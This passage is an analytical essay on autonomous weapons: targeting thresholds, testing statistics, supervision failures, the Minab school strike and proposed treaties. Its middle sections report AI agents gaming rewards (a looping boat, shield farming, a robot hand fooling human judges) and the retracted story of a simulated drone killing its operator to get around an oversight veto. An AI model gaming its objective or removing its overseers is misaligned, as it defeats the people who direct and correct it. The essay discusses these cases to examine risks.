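Software cannot act on "destroy the guns" until somebody has turned the goal into numbers. Suppose the designers count a strike on a gun as a gain of 10, a strike on anything else as a cost of *c*, and holding fire as 0. If *p* is the probability that an object is a gun, the average value of firing at it is

10*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p* > *c*/(10 + *c*), so the weapon should fire only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. With *c* = 90, the threshold is 0.9, as in the artillery drone's rules.

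| Cost of a wrongful strike, *c* | Firing threshold | Correct strikes that offset one wrongful strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 99 |

Anyone who chooses a threshold is therefore giving a weight to a wrongful strike, whether they mean to or not. The formula also treats holding fire as harmless. If every gun that the drone spares counts as a harm of 80, because it goes on shelling a town, the threshold becomes *c*/(10 + 80 + *c*), which is 0.5 when *c* is 90. If people let the software estimate that harm in flight, the threshold could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 during a mission even though nobody had changed the goal.

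The rule also assumes that the recogniser's score is a true probability. Suppose that, because of distribution shift, only 60% of the objects that score 0.95 in this square are guns. The software calculates an average gain of 10 × 0.95 − 90 × 0.05 = 5 per strike, and fires. The real average gain is 10 × 0.6 − 90 × 0.4 = −30. Four strikes in ten are wrong, though the goal and the rule have not changed since launch.

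In the earlier example of 10 guns among 990 other objects, drones using a threshold of 0.9 made an average of 9.5 correct strikes and 9.9 wrongful ones. By the designers' own values, the total is 95 − 891 = −796, so the drones should not have been launched. One likely cause is the mix of training images. If half of them showed guns, the scores would be calibrated for a place where half the objects are guns, but only one in a hundred is in this square.

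Adaptation can add to these errors, which a drone flying a fixed route would also make. Suppose the drone may circle an object and fire as soon as any view scores above 0.9. If each view of a harvester has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, ten views have a 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, chance of causing at least one. The real increase would be smaller because views of the same harvester resemble each other, but acting on the best score out of many still makes false alarms more likely. Designers can prevent this with a written rule that the drone must average the scores from all its views. Circling would then probably make the drone more accurate.

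### Satisfying the letter of an objective

In these examples, people wrote the firing rule and the drone applied it. Engineers can also have software find its own tactics through reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. Training gradually shifts it towards actions that earn higher rewards.

A learning system can find tactics that people already know. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes agents for simulated air combat that were rewarded based on the whole team's performance. They developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. The agents have only been tested in a simulator, and tests with real hardware are still to come.

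However, training favours whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour, many of this kind. In the best-known case, from 2016, researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Its reward was the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

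Another case comes from the battle game StarCraft II and is closer to combat. Researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, counting damage both to a unit's health and to its shield. Some units' shields grow back. The agents learned to spare those units until the shields had recovered, and then to damage them again. Suppose such a unit has 80 points of health and 80 of shield. Destroying it at once earns 160, whereas draining the shield five times earns 400 and leaves the unit alive. (The figures are invented.)

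Neither reward looks foolish on paper. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon, so designers have to study the reward and the environment together. That is difficult in an open environment, where nobody can list in advance all the features an agent might exploit. Fixing one loophole also does not guarantee that the next version will work as intended. After the researchers closed the shield loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

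*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives a hypothetical military example. Commanders want a weapon to reduce enemy activity, and they measure this by how much gunfire its microphones detect. The weapon begins to attack any source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. No one has reported a weapon doing anything like this.

For the artillery drone, the danger would come from training its search pattern in this way. If the reward counted every object that the recogniser confirmed as a gun, the drone could learn to fly at the angles from which harvesters score above 0.9. A robot hand did something similar in a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount. People watched video clips and judged whether the hand was grasping an object, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved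 this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth. The drone's designers have an easier remedy, because they can base the reward on the simulator's record of what each object really is instead of on the recogniser's output.

A collection of anecdotes cannot show how often such failures occur, but it does show that they are common enough for many separate research groups to have run into them, and that people usually noticed them by watching what the agent did. An agent that circles a lagoon does no harm while its designers discover the failure, but a weapon could, so they have to watch how it behaves before anyone arms it.

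### Learning a goal that was right only in training

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two problems, which can occur in the same agent: goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that looks correct in training but proves wrong in use.

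Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) report the standard experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, so the reward matched the intended goal. But throughout training the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, because both had earned the same reward in every training level.

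Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because the agent keeps its skills while it pursues the wrong goal. A confused drone may crash in a ditch and hurt nobody, but one that has learned to hunt tracked vehicles in fields, because every one it met in training was an enemy gun, will hunt a tracked harvester just as efficiently.

Agents went for the coin far more often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and also finds that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in it. Training therefore did not have to include every position, but the designers had to know to vary the position. For the drone, somebody would have to think of varying the farm machinery.

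*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves why rare cases cause trouble. Standard training maximises the average reward. Suppose the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour in only one training mission out of 1,000. An agent that pursues the intended goal earns a reward of 10 in every mission. One that pursues the wrong goal earns 10 in 999 missions and nothing in the other, for an average of 9.99. Training that stops at a nearly optimal average may therefore leave the wrong goal in place. Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a situation and the reward the agent gets there. In that one mission the regret is the full 10, so the training concentrates on it. The paper proves that this method is robust to goal misgeneralisation, at least for the class of situations it defines.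 The guarantee covers only situations the simulator can produce, so if it cannot produce a harvester, no training method will find the mission in which harvesters matter.

More recently, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether people can predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, many of which it had never seen together, and recorded which object it went to first. The choices were fairly consistent. With a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which object the agent would go to first more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

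The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even if the second stage no longer rewarded them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and new features influenced them much less. If weapons behaved the same way, which nobody has shown, software trained first on tanks and later on self-propelled guns might still rely on tracks to identify targets and give little weight to the gun's barrel.

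Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This is evidence that learned goals can be predicted. But the mazes are deliberately simple, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. For example, Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line about 89% of the time.

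*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives another hypothetical example of this failure. A surveillance drone ordered to identify and track enemy movements follows humanitarian aid convoys instead, because it treats them as suspicious, and neglects real military threats. This could equally be a classification error. If the drone's recogniser mislabels aid lorries as military, the remedy is better recognition. It is a failure of goals only if the drone has learned to follow convoys in general, because every convoy in its training was hostile. Testers could tell the two apart by checking whether the drone still follows lorries that its recogniser has correctly labelled as civilian.

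### The drone that did not kill its operator

The most famous example of a weapon gaming its objective never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A person had the final say on each attack. Hamilton said that the drone killed the operator who was forbidding the strikes, because it earned points for destroying missiles, and that after it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

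Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that the conference's organisers published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had conducted no such simulation. Hamilton still maintained that the outcome was plausible and that nobody would need to run the experiment to see this.

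The story is therefore not evidence about weapons. As a thought experiment, it depends on an odd design in which the drone needs its operator's approval to fire at a missile site but apparently not to fire at the operator. If a separate written rule blocked every shot without approval, as the artillery drone's rules block every shot outside the square, the drone would also need the operator's consent to shoot the operator. The story does illustrate the risk of leaving such a limit to the reward, where training can trade it off against points.

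### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

All these failures make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. The fifth premise is the stronger claim that nobody controls the resulting errors. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, accepts that weapons which learn and adjust themselves are less predictable, and that this reduces human control. But he rejects the stronger claim because control is a matter of degree, and reducing it does not eliminate it.

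According to Miller, a weapon may be only slightly unpredictable if it cannot learn during a mission. He says other factors also matter, including the size of the warhead, the weapon's range, the quality of its sensor data and whether civilians are nearby. A small drone over trenches that civilians left long ago is a different case from a nuclear-armed one, even if both run the same software. Miller suggests that critics should instead argue that people have some control over such weapons, but too little to be morally acceptable. That argument is harder to dismiss, and it has to be assessed separately for each learning-based weapon.

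Miller assumes that lethal weapons no human can override are morally unacceptable, and he wants people either to approve each attack or to be able to stop it. He is therefore not defending weapons like the artillery drone, but his point about degrees of control does not depend on these views.

Wood (2026) defends weapons that operate without supervision, comparing them to a thermostat that uses machine learning to work out how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating to suit. In Wood's example, the owner wears a thick sweater one day, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visitor with a medical condition falls ill. The owner did not foresee this and cannot fully explain how the device works. Wood argues that the owner still controlled the thermostat and simply forgot about the visitor. Similarly, Wood says that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle, but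 with gross negligence.

The rifle example also shows how little "control" can mean. The shooter decides whether to fire but does not control where the bullet lands, and this distinction may matter little to the person it hits. A critic of autonomous weapons can accept everything Wood says about controlling the weapon and still object that nobody controls its errors.

A better answer to the critic is that people can control how often errors happen without controlling each one. A commander cannot know which tractor the recogniser will mislabel as a target, but if testers have measured its false-alarm rate on similar terrain, the commander can estimate the number of wrongful strikes and cancel the mission if it is too high. This works only if the measured rate still holds, which it may not over unfamiliar ground.

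Learning during a mission can make the error rate measured in testing out of date. Suppose the drones in a fleet treat a large fire after impact as proof that they hit a gun with ammunition aboard, and adjust their shared recogniser accordingly. Harvesters also burn when hit, because they carry diesel. If, to use invented numbers, each burning harvester raises the false-alarm rate for harvesters by half, a rate of 1% at launch reaches about 7.6% after five of them. This could happen within an hour, and the drones would have recorded all five strikes as successes. Leveringhaus worries about a similar case, in which a child throws a rock at a military robot and the robot learns to treat children in general as threats.

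Wood's argument that people keep control assumes software that does not learn in the field, and Wood thinks weapons that do learn there probably ought not to be used at all. Miller holds that self-learning weapons need not always be prohibited. Much would depend on which parameters may change. A drone that adjusts its steering to compensate for a damaged propeller is learning in flight, but its recogniser and firing rules remain the ones that people tested. Learning that changes the recogniser or firing rules is riskier, and Brown and Young's results offer little reassurance about it. Their model uses an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue, and a weapon that learned in battle would acquire part of that history after its last test.

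So the fifth premise is plausible for a weapon that rewrites its own targeting software in flight. For a weapon that varies only its route, timing, target and tactics, the premise also requires that nobody has measured or could measure its error rate in the place of use. That will sometimes be true, but it depends on what testing has been done or is possible.

### Soldiers choose their methods too

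Armies have long given people a goal and left the method to them. A commander may order a lieutenant to stop the guns from shelling the town by noon and let her decide the route, timing and tactics. The commander cannot predict what she will do, but nobody would call the platoon uncontrolled for that reason. Leveringhaus noted in 2013 that soldiers do not choose their own targets, because they act under orders, and that the same is true of machines that people program to attack particular things.

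But the lieutenant understands much that isn't in the order, including that the commander wants the town to be safe. If she finds that friendly troops have captured the guns, she will not destroy them, and if the crews have fled and refugees are sheltering around the guns, she will probably radio for instructions. No one has to list these exceptions for her. The boat race is modest evidence that people infer the purpose of a task without effort. Human players saw the same score as the agent and could have circled the same lagoon, but they understood that the point of a race is to finish it.

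This reply is good when the danger is taking an objective too literally, but weaker when the danger is misidentifying a target. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq knew they must not attack allied helicopters, but they misidentified the ones they saw. A lieutenant who mistook the harvester for a gun would also attack it.

Soldiers can also refuse to carry out an order. In 2022 Leveringhaus argued that this ability is part of human agency in war, and that soldiers have often held their fire out of pity or mercy when they were allowed to kill. An autonomous weapon that has picked its target will attack it. Leveringhaus concedes that high-altitude bombing already makes it hard to reconsider an attack, and that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of the ability to refuse.

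Leveringhaus is less willing to accept the defence that people are unpredictable too. One objection is that a fully armed weapon system can do far more damage than any single soldier. This is persuasive for an autonomous submarine, but much less so for a drone with one small warhead, unless the same fault makes a whole fleet of drones attack harvesters. Another objection is that such weapons were unlikely, at the time, to perform better than people, which only tests comparing the two can settle.

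Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they might supply some of the understanding that the lieutenant has and the drone lacks. A current model could easily explain what a boat race is for. But Dharna and colleagues conclude from their case studies that such models have not solved the problem and can make it worse. A model might describe what people meant and still do what its training rewarded. Armies find out whether lieutenants can be trusted with what an order leaves unsaid by watching them on exercises, including some where the order turns out not to fit the situation. A model that chooses its own methods would need at least as many of these exercises, with scenes its makers had not used in training.

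## Whether errors can be kept within bounds

A good record in exercises is limited evidence of how a lieutenant or a drone will perform on the next mission. For a drone, statisticians can calculate how limited that evidence is. Armed forces can also restrict where and when a weapon operates and have people monitor it, but accident researchers doubt that such measures can prevent every failure.

### What a clean test proves

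Suppose testers show the artillery drone's recogniser *n* independently chosen non-targets, and it raises no false alarms. If its true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, testers reject every value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The largest remaining value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a false alarm, testers can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 such trials, and more if the recogniser makes any mistakes.

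| False alarms in the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | about 10,500 |

Good recognisers will also often fail the test. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half of what the testers allow, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a false alarm. Its makers will be tempted to adjust it and try again. If they submit five versions, each with a true rate of exactly 0.1%, there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass, so testers need to count the failed attempts as well.

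Someone must first set a tolerance level, meaning how reliable the weapon must be, by weighing its value, its cost and who bears its risks. If the weapon mistakes 0.1% of non-targets for targets, about one wrongful strike can be expected in a square with 990 non-targets. A commander who wants no more than one wrongful strike in a hundred such missions needs an error rate of about 0.001%, which takes 300,000 trials without an error to show. A computer can label 300,000 images quickly, but collecting that many independent images is expensive. If they all show the same forty harvesters, the test is closer to forty trials than to 300,000.

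Each result also applies only to the conditions tested. Four seasons, three kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations. Running 3,000 trials for each would take 180,000 trials and still leave out any condition that nobody listed.

Random sampling solves part of this problem, because it lets people put a limit on the error rate in an open environment without knowing which errors will occur. Suppose the drone flies unarmed over farmland like that in the square and records every object it would have struck, and people then check the record. Flights over four such squares would supply 3,960 non-targets. If the recogniser flags none of them and the trials are independent, its false-alarm rate on that kind of farmland at that time of year is very probably below 0.1%. This limit covers irrigation rigs and film crews as well as harvesters, because nobody has to list objects to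 sample them.

The limit holds only while conditions stay the same, and conditions change in war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons make these systems less reliable in war than in peacetime. The enemy may also hold the farmland that testers most need to sample.

### Reliable where, and for whom

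*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal Ethik und Militär, argues that no single figure can describe a weapon's reliability. Its main example is a rifle whose reliability is measured only by how often it jams. The same rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make it unreliable within an hour. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech will also get better results from it than a novice. The article concludes that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a particular task and user. It also rejects direct comparisons between machines and people, and proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones.

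The article's other example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. If such a missile hits a civilian transmitter, the article faults the people who fired it there, because the missile did what an informed user would have predicted. The harvester strike is different because nobody can describe as briefly what the recogniser will classify as a gun. The article's partial answer is that assault dogs and soldiers are also opaque but can still be highly reliable. That is a fair point about error rates, since a handler trusts a dog because of its record, and a drone can have a record too.

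However, users have less influence over the artillery drone once it is in the air. A marine can clear sand from a rifle during a fight, but the drone's crew do their work before launch, when they choose the place, load the maps and decide whether to send it. If the results depend on how well they do this, testers should use ordinary crews instead of the manufacturer's engineers.

### Legal review of new weapons

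Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state does its own review and need not publish the result.

Much of the review of an autonomous weapon concerns the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that if users cannot "understand, predict or explain" a weapon's output, firing it is like firing blind. How much this argument rules out depends on what counts as prediction. Hardly any learned recogniser will pass if reviewers must be able to explain every label it assigns, but a well-tested one that no longer learns might pass if they only need to predict how often it errs.

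Learning during a mission also undermines the review, because the weapon may attack with software that no reviewer has examined. Reviewers could try to approve a method of learning instead of a finished version, but this is far harder than testing a fixed program, because they would have to show that nothing the weapon might encounter could push its false-alarm rate above the tolerance level.

### Limits on place, time and target

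Operating limits can reduce errors without any change to the recogniser. Suppose the commander starts with the whole square for an hour, then confines the drones to the quarter farthest from the village. Next, the commander cuts the hour to ten minutes, so that less traffic passes through, and finally lets the drones attack only guns that are firing, which they recognise by the muzzle flash. (The figures are invented, and the recogniser detects 95% of the guns throughout.)

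| Operating limits | Guns it may attack | Non-targets | False-alarm rate | Expected correct strikes | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square, one hour | 10 | 990 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| One quarter, one hour | 6 | 200 | 1% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| One quarter, ten minutes | 4 | 100 | 1% | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| One quarter, ten minutes, firing guns only | 2 | 100 | 0.01% | 1.9 | 0.01 |

The limits cut wrongful strikes by a factor of about 1,000 and correct strikes by a factor of five. This is a serious military disadvantage, since eight of the ten guns are now out of reach. The enemy can also protect the other two by holding fire while drones are overhead, though that gives the town ten minutes without shelling.

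The number of warheads also limits the number of wrongful strikes, even if every test result is wrong. If a commander launches five drones with one warhead each, there can be at most five wrongful strikes.

The ICRC wants a treaty to make limits of this kind compulsory. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also require human supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon, and would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC argues that commanders must judge, before launch, whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time in the period. That is manageable for ten minutes in a quarter of the square, but for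 the full hour they would have to make forecasts about nearly a thousand objects.

Most current practice is already close to this, since armed forces mostly use such weapons against military equipment, away from civilians and under supervision. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, would avoid the problem of a lorry that carries shells in the morning and families in the afternoon. It would not prevent an attack on the harvester, because the recogniser misclassifies it as such an object.

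The ban on use near civilians would save the harvester's driver, but only by keeping the drone out of the square. Operating limits work partly by making the environment less open. An army whose town is being shelled from farmland may find that limit hard to accept, and the enemy would have a reason to put its guns among farms.

The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt claims that engineers can make a weapon reliably lawful if its permitted behaviour is narrow enough. The last row of the table shows how that could be true. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes human certification, in which people would approve a weapon after rigorous testing and before use, and rely less on controlling it during an attack. The two ideas work well together if the certificate lists the tested conditions, because a commander about to send the drone over snow could then see that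 nobody had certified it for snow.

### People who watch the machine

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three kinds of system. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for a person's approval. A supervised system continues unless a person stops it. In a fully autonomous system, nobody can intervene in time. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do from the start of a failure until somebody corrects it.

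The speed of the strikes and of the supervisor's response matters as much as accuracy. If a group of drones makes one strike every twenty seconds, and the supervisor needs two minutes to notice a fault and stop them, six strikes will happen first. A supervisor who must approve each strike can stop the first mistaken one, but only if they can tell it is wrong. A harvester that looks like a gun in the drone's picture may look like one to the supervisor too.

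Supervision can fail, as it did with the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and had received no identification signal from it. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.

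A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre writes in his later book *Army of None* that the system had displayed a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired by itself.

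A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. Non-targets therefore far outnumbered targets, as in a square with 990 non-targets and 10 guns. With dozens of Patriot batteries operating, even a very unlikely failure had many chances to happen. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army for decades, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

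Adding more people does not necessarily help keep errors within bounds. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), cites aerospace research showing that automation can give operators more to think about while leaving them less aware of what is going on, because they must work out what the machine is doing before they can intervene. UNIDIR concludes that teams of people and machines cannot prevent unintended harm on their own.

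### AI advice and the Minab school strike

Similar problems arise when software only advises. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the Minab school strike of February 2026 involved two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The missiles were not autonomous weapons, because they flew to a target chosen before launch. Maven gives recommendations to the people who plan attacks, and the ICRC does not count such software as an autonomous weapon either.

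Erfan's headline goes further than the findings it reports. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, reported that outdated satellite images and staff cuts had contributed to the strike, along with the flawed intelligence and overreliance on AI already described. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, fewer than Iranian state media had reported, and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

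These accounts are compatible, because software can recommend a target and a person can approve it without checking properly. If that happened, the approval step existed but provided little protection against error. How much it provided is hard to judge without the review, which members of Congress demanded in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the review had been nearly finished for months, but that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections.

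US Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work if the software compares the target list with recent images and flags a military site that now has a playground. It would achieve little if it checked targets against the same outdated records used to select them, as reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

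### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

Scharre and UNIDIR both draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, with "no slack or buffer or give" between parts, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. UNIDIR's examples are the Chernobyl reactor, two American space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, all of which had careful designs, trained staff and backup systems.

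A fleet of artillery drones could have an accident of this kind even if every part passed its tests. Suppose the enemy jams the satellite signal, so the drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Farmers have just cut the wheat, so the fields no longer match the pictures, and the drones calculate that they are two kilometres west of their true position. They then search a strip that the commander had excluded because people were harvesting there. The jamming also cuts the radio link, so the supervisor cannot recall them. The engineers had prepared for jamming, changed fields and a lost link, but had tested each separately.

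Scharre concludes that better design, testing and training can reduce the risk of such accidents but cannot eliminate it, and that over a long enough period failures in complex systems are "inevitable". This supports the claim that some error will occur over many uses, though the rate may still be lowered. Airlines also run complex, tightly coupled systems and have made fatal crashes very rare. But they make millions of similar flights in peacetime and investigate their failures, whereas an army may use a new weapon for the first time in a war, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail.

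Accident theory suggests some practical measures, most of which loosen the coupling. Designers could make a drone return home whenever it loses both its satellite signal and its radio link, or make a fleet pause after every three strikes until a person has looked at the results. Both measures would slow attacks and reduce the number of targets hit, and an enemy could exploit the first by jamming both signals to send the drones home.

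### One fault in every copy

Every drone in a fleet runs the same software, so the drones tend to make the same errors at the same time. If 200 gunners each meet one harvester of a new model, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a gun, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 10, and the chance of more than 20 is well under 1%. If 200 drones meet those harvesters instead, there might be a 5% chance that their shared recogniser mistakes every one for a gun and a 95% chance that it mistakes none. The expected number of wrongful strikes would still be 10, but the actual number would be either 200 or zero.

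In Scharre's worst case, one weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and many others of its type do the same. He considers the danger to civilians as well as to an army's own troops, and calls the killing of those troops on this scale mass fratricide. A supervisor who can halt one faulty weapon might not be able to halt hundreds.

The commander can reduce this danger by launching the drones in stages. If ten go first and people check what they hit before the others take off, a fault that affects every harvester will cause at most ten wrongful strikes. Since all the drones run the same software, how the first ten behave is good evidence of how the other 190 will, which would not be true of gunners. But the delay gives the enemy time to move its guns, and people will learn nothing about how the drones treat harvesters if the first ten do not meet any.

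Another remedy is to give each drone two different recognisers and let it fire only if both agree. If each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be 0.01%. But the errors of real programs are seldom independent. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification for deciding when to launch an interceptor missile. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two recognisers trained on the same photographs, none of which showed a harvester, would probably share mistakes too.

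### Proposed rules for weapons that keep learning

States and international bodies have proposed several ways to restrict weapons whose behaviour can change after activation. The broadest appeal came in October 2023, when the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, as Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. Their example was weapons controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description fits systems that keep learning during a mission reasonably well, but not a recogniser whose software is fixed before use.

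The ICRC took a more careful position in 2026. Its main concern is machine learning that lets a weapon change how it functions after an attack has begun, so that it uses force in ways its user did not foresee. It also doubts that commanders could lawfully direct complex swarms whose behaviour they could predict only as a set of probabilities, and considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. This second argument is weaker, because artillery officers also predict where shells will land only as a set of probabilities, and the law permits artillery when the spread is small enough for the target. Whether a swarm is banned should depend on how large the uncertainty is and whether anyone has measured it.

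In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, China listed five features of the weapons it thought states should discuss: they are lethal, they act without human intervention throughout the mission, nobody can stop them once they have started, their effects are indiscriminate, and they evolve. By "evolution", China meant that a weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". That feature directly addresses learning during a mission. But if a weapon must have all five features to count, the definition covers almost nothing. For example, it would exclude a drone that rewrote its own recogniser in flight if somebody could still switch the drone off.

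In 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, used a similar test without China's other conditions on stopping the weapon or on indiscriminate effects. It advised France to renounce weapons that can change their own operating rules, especially those for attacking targets, beyond a set framework and without any assessment by commanders. This test would let a drone learn to fly with a damaged propeller but not let it learn a new way to recognise a gun.

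None of these proposals is binding. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention makes decisions by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states that objected, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers such weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules.

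The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even if the experts agree to forbid in-mission learning, states will find the rule hard to enforce, because a drone with a frozen recogniser can look exactly like one whose recogniser keeps changing. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the software before launch and compare it with one taken after the flight. A drone that destroys itself on impact would have to transmit the second fingerprint just before it strikes.

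## Whether anyone is morally responsible for the errors

Tests, operating limits and treaties can make wrongful strikes rarer, but some will still happen. The argument's sixth premise is that people are morally responsible only for what they control. If nobody controls the weapon's errors, nobody is morally responsible for the death of the harvester's driver. In the argument, this is a reason not to use such weapons at all.

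### From prediction to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the argument its name in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*, which was about learning machines in general. Marino and Tamburrini set out his reasoning in four steps:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning machine will do in normal use.
2. They therefore lack full control over the chain of events that may end in harm.
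3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it.
4. Nobody else is responsible either, so there is a responsibility gap.

Matthias sets a high standard for control. To be responsible, people must know the particular facts surrounding their action and be able to choose freely among alternatives in light of those facts. The commander who launched the artillery drone does not meet this standard, having not known that a harvester was standing at the edge of the field.

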